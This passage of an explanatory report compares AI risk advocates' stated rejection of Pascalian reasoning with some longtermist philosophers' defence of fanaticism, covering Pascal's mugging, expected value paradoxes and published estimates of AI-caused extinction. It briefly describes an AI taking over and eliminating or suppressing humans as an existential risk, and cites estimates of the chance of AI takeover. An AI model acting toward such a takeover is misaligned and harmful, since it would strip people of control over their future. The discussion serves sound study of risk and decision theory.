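# AI risk advocates' rejection of Pascalian reasoning and longtermist philosophers' acceptance of fanaticism

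## Small probabilities, large stakes and the terms of the dispute

Pascalian reasoning means arguing for an action that has only a tiny chance of success because the payoff would be enormous. Several prominent people who work on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) say that they reject it and would not base a project on such odds. A group of philosophers close to them, with overlapping donors and members, has argued that people should accept it because every way of avoiding it is worse. Both groups want more money and work to go into preventing catastrophes that could end human civilisation, so an outsider may reasonably wonder whether the movement has a single view.

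### Expected value

The dispute starts from expected value, a standard way of comparing risky options. An option's expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes. Suppose a donor can pay for a treatment that will certainly save 10 people, or for a project that has a 1-in-100 chance of saving 2,000 people and will otherwise save nobody. The treatment has an expected value of 10 lives, and the project has an expected value of 0.01 × 2,000 = 20 lives. Expected value theory ranks options by expected value alone, so on this theory the project is better, even though it will probably fail.

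*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) describes a choice where the same calculation is much harder to accept. One option saves a thousand lives for certain. The other gives a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion lives (a 1 followed by 18 zeros). The gamble has an expected value of a million lives, a thousand times that of the safe option, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die and save no one. Greaves and MacAskill granted that, intuitively, it seems at least permissible to save the thousand.

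### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, argued that it is rational to live as a believer even if God probably does not exist. A believer gives up something finite and, if God exists, gains eternal life. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite reward, gives an infinite expected value, which outweighs any finite loss. A common reply is that there are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven, so belief and disbelief both have infinite expected value and the calculation favours neither.

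Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought this reply was enough to answer the wager. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) he asked whether it also answered a version with finite payoffs. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers devised by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 3s, each raised to the power of the next. Even this number, which is far smaller than the mugger's, would take far more material to write out in ordinary digits than the known universe contains.

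The threat is absurdly improbable, but Yudkowsky's point was that the number of threatened victims can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. He had in mind Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor in which the probability of a hypothesis halves with every extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. Ten more bits make a hypothesis about a thousand times less probable. Adding an arrow to the number of victims takes only a few bits, yet it multiplies the stakes by a factor too large to write out. Someone who maximizes expected value will therefore pay the mugger.

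Yudkowsky wrote that he would "sooner question my grasp of 'rationality'" than give the mugger five dollars, but he admitted that he had no satisfactory account of what was wrong with the calculation. This worried him because, while a person would dismiss the mugger, an AI that strictly followed such calculations would base all its actions on tiny differences between tiny probabilities.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance that he will keep his word at about 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents, which ought to make the deal attractive at those odds. But the wallet holds 10 livres, and Pascal thinks the man far less likely to deliver 20,000 livres than 100,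 so for now he still refuses.

Then the mugger claims magical powers and offers happy days of life instead of money. Pascal gives a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion that the man has such powers and will keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so a promise of 10 quadrillion extra days would make the trade fair. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, which gives Pascal an expected 100 days in exchange for one, and Pascal hands over the wallet. Because Pascal assigns the same probability to every promise, the mugger can always name a payoff large enough to persuade him. Bostrom's Pascal also places no upper limit on how good an outcome can be and values 2,000 happy days exactly twice as much as 1,000.

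In a hypothetical case, a mugger promises to save a billion lives, and his listener believes him with a probability of 1 in a trillion. He then raises the promise three times, multiplying it by a thousand each time. The probability she assigns might fall only tenfold at each step, or it might fall a thousandfold, in proportion to the promise.

| Lives promised | Probability, if doubt grows tenfold | Expected lives saved | Probability, if doubt grows in proportion | Expected lives saved |
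|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 in 1 trillion | 0.001 | 1 in 1 trillion | 0.001 |
| 1 trillion | 1 in 10 trillion | 0.1 | 1 in 1 quadrillion | 0.001 |
| 1 quadrillion | 1 in 100 trillion | 10 | 1 in 1 quintillion | 0.001 |
| 1 quintillion | 1 in 1 quadrillion | 1,000 | 1 in 1 sextillion | 0.001 |

The mugger can eventually succeed by raising the stakes unless doubt grows in proportion to them. One well-known response therefore assumes that the chance of anyone having the power to affect 10ⁿ people is only about 1 in 10ⁿ. Yudkowsky had considered a related penalty, on hypotheses that need a lot of computation, but distrusted it. The penalty would block the mugging, but it would also favour the idea that the galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop, since a backdrop takes less computing than real galaxies.

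Another response is to set a probability threshold and ignore any outcome less likely than that, however much is at stake. *Pascal's mugging*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good), objects that any particular threshold looks arbitrary. Worse, whether a risk falls below the threshold can depend on how one describes the risk. For example, a danger of 1 in 100 per century is also a danger of about 1 in 5.2 billion per minute.

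A Pascal's mugging requires both vast stakes and a minuscule probability. EA Forum contributors complain that people misapply the term to any high-stakes case, whatever the odds. The scenario need not involve magic. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint, citing plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday act could alter it. This version is much closer to the arguments people make for real projects.

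### Fanaticism

Philosophers have a name for the general principle behind these cases. Fanaticism is the thesis that for any sure modest good and any probability above zero, some finite payoff is large enough that the gamble is better. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, gave it a formal statement, which in slightly simplified symbols runs:

*For every value v and every probability p above zero, there is a finite value V such that V with probability p, and nothing otherwise, is better than v for certain.*

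One first fixes the sure good, v, and the probability, p, and only then looks for a payoff, V, large enough to make the gamble better. Under expected value theory, the gamble is better whenever V is greater than v divided by p. If the choice is between a thousand lives for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving V lives, V has to exceed a quadrillion. If the chance drops to 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, V has to exceed 10¹⁰³, which is still a finite number. Anyone who accepts expected value theory and sets no upper limit on value is therefore committed to fanaticism. Accepting fanaticism does not require accepting expected value theory, however, and Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism does not assume it.

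One way to resist Pascal's mugger is to set an upper limit on utility. Many economists rank gambles by expected utility, where utility rises with value but may level off. If no outcome can be worth more than a million units of utility, a one-in-a-trillion chance of any outcome can be worth at most a millionth of a unit, so the mugger's offer is worth almost nothing.

Wilkinson illustrated what is at stake with a choice he called Dyson's Wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson. A donor can give $2,000 to an anti-malaria charity, where it is assumed to be certain to prevent one death, or to speculative research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. There is a tiny chance that this donation, and only this one, would make it possible to run blissful minds on such computers for ever. Expected value theory favours the research even if the chance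 is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson's example involves infinitely many future lives, but he noted that a large enough finite number gives the same result.

Fanaticism does not imply that any real-world gamble has a payoff large enough to justify it. The word is a technical label, not an accusation of zealotry, although the confusion is understandable given the term's history. Wilkinson traced this use of the word to Bostrom and to Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who treated even a weak form of the thesis as a reason to reject any moral theory that implies it. The EA Forum's *Fanaticism* entry still defines fanaticism as an apparent problem for moral theories, whereas Wilkinson uses the word for a claim he believes to be true. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) defends an intermediate view, that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most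 sweeping forms of fanaticism and of its denial.

### Longtermism and existential risk

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism makes the further claim that the long-run future is the most important consideration in the largest decisions. Greaves and MacAskill, who gave the standard defence of strong longtermism, define the far future as everything after a point perhaps a hundred years away. They apply the view to how a society or a donor should spend money to do good, and to how a person should choose a career. In these cases, they claim, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near term.

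The argument in Greaves and MacAskill's "The Case for Strong Longtermism" rests mostly on how many people may live in the future. Their main estimate of the expected number is 10²⁴. Their most restricted estimate is 10¹⁴, which assumes 10 billion lives a century for a million years and no settlement of space. Even on the restricted estimate, lowering the risk of near-term extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (1 in 100 million) is equivalent to saving a million lives. On the main estimate, it is equivalent to saving ten quadrillion. For comparison, they put the cost of saving a life with anti-malarial bednets at around $4,000.

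An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A large asteroid could cause extinction. Greaves and MacAskill's example of a lasting loss is an authoritarian state that uses very advanced AI to conquer the world, then hands power to machines that preserve its ideology indefinitely. They also discuss an AI that itself takes over and eliminates or permanently suppresses humans, the outcome that most concerns AI risk advocates.

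Longtermism and fanaticism are separate claims, but the argument for longtermism may depend on fanaticism. Greaves and MacAskill concede that any single action against extinction is very unlikely to make a significant difference, and that the case for it depends on the difference being enormous if it does. They regard the resulting worry about fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail, though they tentatively conclude that it does not.

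### The parties and the question

MIRI is on the advocates' side. It does research aimed at making AI systems do what people intend, and its co-founder Yudkowsky, who invented the Pascal's mugging thought experiment, would refuse to pay the mugger.

The most important institution on the philosophers' side was the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), a research centre at the University of Oxford that used philosophy, economics and psychology to study how to do the most good. GPI issued both Greaves and MacAskill's paper and Wilkinson's article as working papers, and hosted Wilkinson as a visitor in 2020 while he was developing the article. It closed at the end of July 2025.

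Much of the money in this area comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving 2025). According to GiveWell (2017), a charity evaluator, it began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017. By its own account, it has helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion and has funded AI safety since 2015. In 2021, Greaves and MacAskill knew of no other major foundation with AI safety and policy as a key focus.

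These groups overlap. Greaves and MacAskill cite MIRI as an example of the kind of work their argument supports. Posts on the EA Forum include Wilkinson's *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing*, a series by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo on whether tiny probabilities are a problem for longtermism, and a warning by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, about the perils of maximisation. These links don't commit any of them to the others' views.

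This report examines whether AI risk advocates' rejection of Pascalian reasoning is consistent with longtermist philosophers' acceptance of fanaticism, and whether the advocates and their funders act on the principle they state. It begins with what advocates have said about one-in-a-million chances and why some philosophers accept fanaticism. A probability in this debate may be the chance that a catastrophe happens, that a whole project prevents it, or that a single contribution makes the difference, and a charge of contradiction means little until it is clear which one a speaker has in mind. With that distinction made, the report compares the two positions, then considers whether advocates fall back on tiny probabilities when someone challenges their estimates and what the funders' rules and grants reveal.

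## What AI risk advocates have said about one-in-a-million chances

Yudkowsky made the best-known disavowal of Pascalian reasoning in a 2013 post on LessWrong, a forum he founded for discussing rationality and AI. He disclaimed "all forms of Pascalian reasoning" about existential risk. He wrote that he had always rejected Pascal's wager on practical grounds, because people who build their lives around odds of 1 in 10,000, however large the prize, are "almost certainly doomed in practice".

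A commenter replied that such a person is doomed 9,999 times out of 10,000. The joke contains a fair objection. Someone who maximises expected value takes the gamble knowing it will almost certainly fail, so near-certain failure doesn't by itself show that the gamble is a mistake.

Yudkowsky's main reason was that if one development has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, something else should have a larger chance of an equally huge effect, and people should work on that instead. Humanity faces several developments that could decide its future, including AI, advanced biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and the enhancement of human intelligence. In a comment from the same year, he added that it is "logically rude" to argue that a probability can be as tiny as one likes, because the conclusion then no longer depends on the evidence.

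Yudkowsky limited this disavowal in the same post, writing that nobody can justifiably trade off tiny probabilities of reducing existential risk against efforts that do not bring about "a happy intergalactic civilization". He seems to have meant that ordinary good causes cannot outweigh even a tiny improvement in humanity's prospects, and that people can ignore tiny probabilities only because larger ones are available.

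In a later post he regretted inventing the term "Pascal's mugging", since people had begun to apply it to any charitable appeal with high stakes. He had meant it for numbers such as 3↑↑↑3. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, and he thought that stakes on this scale should not cause the problem. He also thought that people who live before the arrival of superhuman AI should expect to find many reasonably likely ways to affect the whole future, so they have no need to pursue unlikely ones.

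### Fermi's 10 percent

Much of the 2013 post is about the opposite mistake of giving something important too low a probability. Yudkowsky's example was Enrico Fermi. Leo Szilard, the first physicist to see that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, wanted Fermi to take the idea seriously, and Fermi's response was "Nuts!" When Isidor Rabi, another physicist, asked him why, Fermi said there was only a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction, by which he meant 10 percent. Rabi answered that 10 percent is not remote if it means that people may die.

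Yudkowsky thought 10 percent was too low, because nothing in the physics of the time made a chain reaction improbable. He also suspected that Fermi had made the number up, and would have said 1 percent, or 1 in 10,000, if he had foreseen Rabi's answer. So he did not read the story as a success for multiplying a low probability by a high impact, although it looks like one.

Yudkowsky described two ways to lower one's probability estimate for almost anything. One is to list many conditions that must all hold and leave out other routes to the same result. The other is to put the person making a claim into an unflattering category, such as people who think the fate of the world depends on them. Someone who uses these methods and also refuses to act on tiny probabilities will ignore real dangers. He therefore rejects any rule of reasoning that would "screw over the planet" if a real danger appeared.

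Some commenters thought he had been unfair to Fermi. When Fermi gave his estimate, nobody had yet observed that splitting uranium releases neutrons, which a chain reaction requires. Herbert Anderson, Fermi's research partner, later wrote that nothing known at the time guaranteed that it did, so 10 percent may have been a sensible estimate. This weakens the example, but people can still lower an estimate to escape an argument.

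### The numbers Yudkowsky gave in comments

One reader asked Yudkowsky whether he counted 10 percent as a Pascalian probability, and another asked whether a 10 percent chance of an asteroid strike would deserve less effort than a simple expected-value calculation suggests. He answered that he was usually fine with dropping "a one-time probability of 0.1%" from his calculations. He considered 10 percent much too high to drop from a major strategic decision, though he would be uncomfortable building his life around it. If an asteroid had a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity and nobody was doing anything about it, he would keep working on AI while "screaming pretty loudly about the asteroid on the side".

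Someone replied in the same thread that a probability is Pascalian when it is too small for anyone to state meaningfully. On this view, if humanity's future were safe unless one particular person won the lottery, worrying about that win would not be Pascalian, because anyone could calculate its tiny chance.

### Salamon's talk and the 1 in 2,000 remark

Yudkowsky's remark about odds of 1 in 2,000 came out of an argument over whether anyone in the field used Pascalian reasoning. Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, wrote in 2013 that many LessWrong readers seemed to think a Pascal's mugging argument was enough to show that a charity was outstanding. Yudkowsky asked who these "mysterious hosts of silly people" were. A critic cited a talk in support of the Singularity Institute (MIRI's name until 2013). According to the critic, the talk's supporters combined a 1 in 2,000 chance of success with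 seven billion lives.

Yudkowsky replied before watching the video. He promised to distance MIRI from the talk if it offered no better than a 1 in 2,000 chance that friendly AI, his term for AI that is safe and beneficial by design, would save the world. He wrote that he did "not positively engage in long-term projects on the basis of probabilities that low", although he sometimes avoided things because of dangers that small. He thought that at least one effort against existential risk ought to have better odds, and that if none did, people should start one or fund someone who would.

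According to the blog of the magazine The New Atlantis (2009), the speaker, Anna Salamon, closed the 2009 Singularity Summit with a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" of the value and risks of AI research. She multiplied four probabilities in her slides, and Yudkowsky commented on each of them after watching the video.

| Step in Salamon's calculation | Probability | Yudkowsky's comment |
|---|---|---|
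| Someone eventually builds AI | 80% | Seems low, unless it allows for humanity destroying itself first |
| AI without safeguards kills everyone | 80% | A 20% chance of survival would be an "amazing bonanza" |
| People manage to build safeguards | 40% | No comment |
| Current work is the reason they manage | 30% | Arguably too low |
| All four together | About 7% | Not a case of Pascal's wager on its face |

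The exact product is 7.68 percent. Yudkowsky did not necessarily agree with the result, but he thought a 7 percent chance of a large payoff was a reasonable basis for action and compared it to the odds people accept when they start internet companies. He also called seven billion lives far too low a figure, because he thought existential risk outweighs other causes due to the value of future galaxies rather than present lives. He objected to tiny probabilities but not to enormous payoffs.

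On Salamon's slides, the 7 percent was the chance that current work would prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. The New Atlantis blogger guessed that it was the chance of the world ending. By Salamon's numbers, the chance of catastrophe without safeguards was 64 percent (80 percent of 80 percent).

Salamon told her audience that half a day of work, or $100 of funding, would save something like 800 lives, and a slide emphasised the point. Readers discussed this claim on LessWrong in 2011, in response to a fundraising drive by the Singularity Institute (2011), whose major donors had offered to match gifts up to $125,000. One commenter calculated that eight lives per dollar is roughly a billionth of seven billion, so each dollar would give about a one-in-a-billion chance of averting extinction. Doubling the institute's budget for a year would then give a chance of about 1 in 2,000,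 a figure that appeared on none of Salamon's slides. The calculation implies a budget of around $500,000.

That commenter did not find the result obviously crazy. Another wrote that a back-of-the-envelope calculation producing such a number is probably wrong. A third, Peter Wildeford, called eight lives per dollar "an awful, awful lot" and said he would give his money to the institute if the claim were true.

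The figure of 1 in 2,000 was therefore one reader's estimate of what a doubled budget would achieve. Yudkowsky took it as the chance that friendly AI would save the world, and refused those odds. He had distinguished between a project's overall chance of success and the effect of extra funding in the same argument, and he later added to his post that his rule applies to large projects, not to each extra dollar.

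The critic admitted that the number came from the discussion rather than the video, then attacked the 30 percent. The critic argued that a donor needs the chance that humanity survives if MIRI gets the money and dies if it does not. Few donors could be 30 percent sure of that about any organisation, since even startups, which attempt nothing so difficult, usually fail. Yudkowsky answered that the 30 percent was one link in a chain, not a standalone estimate. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because he had defended the figure by saying that any successful effort would probably owe something to MIRI, and a project can owe something to MIRI without depending on it.

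In a version of Salamon's remark that circulated in 2013, each dollar given to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute saves eight lives. That cannot be her 2009 wording, because the organisation had a different name then.

### Karnofsky and Bensinger

In a 2013 comment, Karnofsky disavowed Pascalian reasoning more carefully than Yudkowsky did. He held that the possibility of a vast gain neither disqualifies a charity nor shows that it is a good one. In his view, donors should support an existential risk charity only if it makes a strong case for its likely impact, and pointing out that even a tiny chance of success has a high expected value does not make that case. He did not name a probability below which he would refuse to give.

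Karnofsky was objecting to a way of estimating an action's value. Suppose that one action has a 1-in-10-billion chance of saving 10³⁰ lives and another has a 50 percent chance of saving one life. By these figures, the first saves 200 quintillion times as many lives in expectation. But whoever made the estimate may have exaggerated the first action's chance of success, or overlooked the good that follows from saving the one person, which might include a small chance of an enormous impact. Karnofsky expected that further thought would usually narrow the gap. He did not claim that extremely low probabilities are always mistakes. If someone picks a random whole number between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰, for example, a listener has to give some of the numbers a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ or less.

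The statement closest to the phrase "one in a million" is a 2022 LessWrong comment, probably by Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications at MIRI. The commenter wrote that it would be silly to focus on interventions with a one-in-a-million chance of vastly improving the future when others have a one-in-a-thousand chance. The commenter gave the same reason for ignoring unlikely dangers, such as a supervolcano destroying humanity, while more plausible ones, such as bioterrorism, remain.

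Bensinger was answering a suggestion that work on AI safety might no longer be worthwhile because humanity's chance of survival was so small. One commenter proposed discounting altruistic efforts once their odds of success fell to around 1 in 1,000, which he considered roughly the level at which an event would be expected less than once in human history. He withdrew the objection for anyone who put the odds above 1 percent. Bensinger offered 1 in 100, a figure he said he had pulled out of a hat, as an example of odds that are dire but far too high to justify giving up.

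He did write that if hard work could only raise humanity's odds of survival from 1 in 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ to five times that, the work would obviously not be worth doing. He did not say where between those odds and one in a million a chance becomes too small to act on.

| Speaker | Year | Odds | What the odds refer to | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2013 | 1 in 10,000 | A life plan bringing a huge payoff | Almost certainly doomed in practice |
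| Yudkowsky | 2013 | 1 in 2,000 | Friendly AI saving the world | Too low for a long-term project |
| Yudkowsky | 2013 | 1 in 1,000 | A one-time event | Usually fine to drop from calculations |
| Yudkowsky | 2013 | 7 in 100 | Current work preventing an AI catastrophe | A reasonable basis for action |
| Yudkowsky | 2013 | 1 in 10 | A catastrophe such as an asteroid strike | Much too high to drop from major strategy |
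| Bensinger (probably) | 2022 | 1 in 1,000,000 | An intervention vastly improving the future | Silly to pursue if another offers 1 in 1,000 |
| Bensinger (probably) | 2022 | 1 in 100 | Humanity surviving | Far too high to justify giving up |

In these statements, the advocates did not say they would refuse to work on a one-in-a-million risk, although people sometimes summarize their position that way. Bensinger was discussing an intervention with a one-in-a-million chance of working, and he rejected it only because better interventions exist. Yudkowsky's strictest numbers are also chances of success. He treated small chances of disaster differently, since he sometimes avoids dangers as unlikely as 1 in 2,000.

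### How large advocates think the risk is

These statements matter because most advocates think that AI is quite likely to cause a catastrophe. In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, the writer Ozy Brennan described asking AI safety workers how likely humanity was to go extinct in the next decade. They answered 10, 20 or 50 percent, for example, and occasionally 99 percent. Nobody gave a tiny probability and then appealed to the number of future people at stake.

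Brennan interviewed people informally for a magazine article rather than running a survey, and the post doesn't say how many people were interviewed. Brennan also pointed to a selection effect, since people who conclude that AI will soon cause extinction look for jobs preventing it, while people who expect it only to automate software engineering do something else. Groupthink may push the estimates up further, because 50 percent can seem moderate among people who say 99 percent.

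Brennan's figure was "maybe 1%", about the chance that a person has red hair. Brennan thought that people can reason tolerably well about odds of 1 in 100, or even 1 in 10,000, but only confuse themselves at 1 in a billion. In the post, Brennan was equally scathing about people who use a 1-in-a-sextillion chance of improving the long-term future to decide what to work on and critics who use such arguments to dismiss all work on existential risk.

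In September 2026, the subject reached a much wider public after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, accused the leading AI laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collected the first four estimates below.

| Source of estimate | Date | Probability | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | Human extinction within a decade |
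| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | Reported September 2026 | 10–20% | AI causing human extinction |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | Reported September 2026 | Up to 20% | AI catastrophe |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Buck Shlegeris, AI safety researcher | 2026 | About 35% | AI takeover within ten years |
| 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk | February 2026 | 25% (median) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 |
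| Ozy Brennan | Undated | About 1% | Human extinction, in answer to a question about the next decade |

These estimates are of different outcomes. An AI takeover, for example, might not kill everyone. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, put the chance of human extinction at about 25 percent if AI takes over, and Shlegeris said he mostly agreed with Greenblatt's analysis. Multiplying Greenblatt's 25 percent by Shlegeris's 35 percent chance of takeover gives about a 9 percent chance of extinction. Amodei's phrase could cover outcomes well short of extinction.

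The summit figure is the median answer of leading people in the field who attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security. Their answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with half between 14 and 50 percent. Some had mostly disempowerment in mind, and one put extinction itself below 10 percent. The question was not limited to AI. One attendee later objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they already shared a set of ideas, and that this group represented perhaps 30 percent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The survey is good evidence of what advocates believe but much weaker evidence of how large the risk is.

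Estimates also change, and some people avoid giving a number. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, MIRI's president, quote others' estimates in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their 2025 book on superhuman AI. They cite Hinton as personally putting the risk above 50 percent in 2024, and Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, as giving a 20 percent chance in 2023 that most people would die within ten years of powerful AI arriving. In September 2026, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, but he gave no figure.

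Yudkowsky and Soares distrust single estimates of the chance of an AI disaster, since the probability depends on what people do about the danger. Someone may give a high number because disaster is hard to prevent, or because people could prevent it but won't. They still argue that even a 5 percent chance of AI killing everyone on Earth would be cause for "extreme alarm" and more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field. They also deny that Yudkowsky is 99.999 percent sure of disaster, and call that degree of confidence insane.

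Concern extends beyond people who work on AI safety. In a 2022 survey of 738 people who had attended two leading machine learning conferences, 48 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction. But there is no general agreement that the risk is large. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise, subject experts and forecasters with strong records estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Excluding seven participants who answered zero, the middle 90 percent of estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent.

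## Why some longtermist philosophers accept fanaticism

Yudkowsky and Bensinger set tiny probabilities aside mainly because they expected to find better odds elsewhere. Philosophers who study fanaticism consider cases where there are no better odds, and a person must choose between a sure good and a long shot at a greater one. They have looked for a general principle for refusing the gamble however large the prize, and have found that every candidate has consequences that are hard to accept.

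Wilkinson concluded that fanaticism is true, though most of the other philosophers in the debate do not go that far. He could name few earlier defenders, among them Pascal and the philosophers Derek Parfit and Alan Hájek, and he thought that even they mostly accepted fanatical rankings only because expected value theory implies them. He therefore argued for fanaticism from weaker premises, which people who reject expected value theory might still accept.

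Fanaticism is counterintuitive, even to Wilkinson, but he gave this little weight because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment he cited, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-1,000,000 chance. In another, people would not pay anything to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. If people treat 1 percent as zero, their intuition that a one-in-a-trillion chance doesn't matter is poor evidence. But Wilkinson's arguments also start from intuitions about small differences in probability, so this point weakens his case too.

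### A chain of good trades

The first argument, which Wilkinson credited to Beckstead, begins with someone who can save one life for certain. She can trade this for a 99 percent chance of saving ten lives, which looks like an excellent trade. Each further trade she is offered multiplies the number of lives by ten and the probability by 0.99.

| Trades made | Lives saved if the gamble succeeds | Probability of success |
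|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99% |
| 2 | 100 | 98.01% |
| 10 | 10 billion | About 90% |
| 69 | 10⁶⁹ | About 50% |
| 459 | 10⁴⁵⁹ | About 1% |
| 1,375 | 10¹³⁷⁵ | About 1 in a million |

Every trade looks as good as the first, since each one multiplies the expected number of lives saved by 9.9. After 1,375 trades, though, she has given up a certain rescue for a gamble that will almost certainly save nobody. Another 1,375 trades would lower the odds of saving anyone to one in a trillion, and further trades could bring them arbitrarily close to zero.

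Anyone who denies that the final gamble is better than the sure life has to reject one of two premises. The first is that each trade is an improvement. Wilkinson called the general version Minimal Trade-Offs: there is some fixed number *r* below 1 such that, for any value *v* and probability *p*, a large enough payoff with probability *r* × *p* is better than *v* with probability *p*. In the table, *r* is 0.99. Wilkinson's own example reduced the probability by only one part in a million at each step, so it would take about 13.8 million trades to reach odds of one in a million. The second premise is that betterness is transitive, meaning that if C is better than B and B is better than A, then C is better than A.

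Most people who resist fanaticism would say that the trades stop being improvements at some point. Someone who thinks no outcome can be better than saving a trillion lives would make the first 12 trades, which give her an 89 percent chance of saving a trillion. She would refuse the thirteenth, however many lives it offered. Someone who ignores all probabilities below one in a million would make 1,374 trades and refuse the next. The threshold does little to prevent strange choices, because by then she has given up a guaranteed rescue for odds barely better than one in a million.

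Wilkinson did not consider this argument decisive. He accepted that some people would sooner give up Minimal Trade-Offs than their opposition to fanaticism, and he saw no obvious further problem with doing so. In the rest of his case, he tries to show that people who give up Minimal Trade-Offs face other problems.

### Recklessness, timidity or intransitivity

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, used the chain of trades to pose a problem for every theory of how to compare gambles. In their example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years that works with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket worth 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is below 1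 in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas proved that any theory of this kind must have at least one of the following properties.

| Property | Definition |
|---|---|
| Recklessness | For any finite payoff and any probability above zero, there is a larger finite payoff that is better at that probability than the first payoff is for certain. |
| Timidity | However strictly one defines a "slight" drop in probability, there is some gamble that no increase in the payoff can improve on if the probability drops slightly. |
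| Intransitivity | There are gambles A, B and C such that A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C. |

The proof builds a chain of gambles. If a theory is not timid, a large enough payoff can always make up for a slight drop in probability, so each gamble can improve on the one before it, from a sure payoff down to any probability above zero. If the theory is also transitive, the last gamble is better than the sure payoff, which makes the theory reckless. Recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism, but Beckstead and Thomas kept the older word "recklessness" because philosophers have used "fanaticism" for several different ideas.

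In a *Summary* of the paper, Francis illustrated the two words with everyday examples. It would be timid to let yourself run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark to pay for a party because your lottery ticket might win.

For anyone who accepts expected value theory, the choice between recklessness and timidity depends on whether value has an upper limit. Beckstead and Thomas doubted that the value of extra years of happy life is limited, and thought a limit even less plausible for some other goods. They especially doubted that there is a limit to how bad suffering can be, since each further year of a bad life does not seem less bad than the one before. Someone who is timid about suffering would risk a much longer period of it to make it slightly less likely.

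They also listed many problems with recklessness. It conflicts with some very plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another. It also leads to an obsession with infinity, in which any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, is better than any finite good that is certain. Many philosophers would use expected utility to deal with uncertainty about which moral theory is correct. Beckstead and Thomas argued that anyone who does this and gives recklessness even a little credence will have to act recklessly.

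Another possible response is to reject the demand for a theory. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a post on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, argues that decision theory fails when values are huge, and that people can then set it aside without being irrational. This response, which is close to Yudkowsky's reaction to the mugger, avoids the paradox. But it doesn't help anyone decide how large a value has to be before decision theory fails, which a donor considering a remote risk would want to know.

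### Inconsistent rankings or extreme sensitivity

Wilkinson's second argument is a dilemma. Suppose someone rejects fanaticism because she thinks no payoff with a one-in-a-million probability is better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. Wilkinson asks what she would say if the sure option saved only one life.

Someone who rejects fanaticism might accept a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives over saving one life for certain. If all the values are multiplied by 1,000, the choice is between saving 1,000 lives for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of saving a trillion, and this time she has to prefer the sure option. Her preferences then violate what Wilkinson called Scale Independence, the principle that multiplying all the values in two gambles by the same positive number does not change which is better. Such a reversal makes sense for money or apples, because a hundredth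 apple is worth less to a person than the first. Wilkinson did not think it made sense for moral value, since saving a life is worth just as much when many others are already safe.

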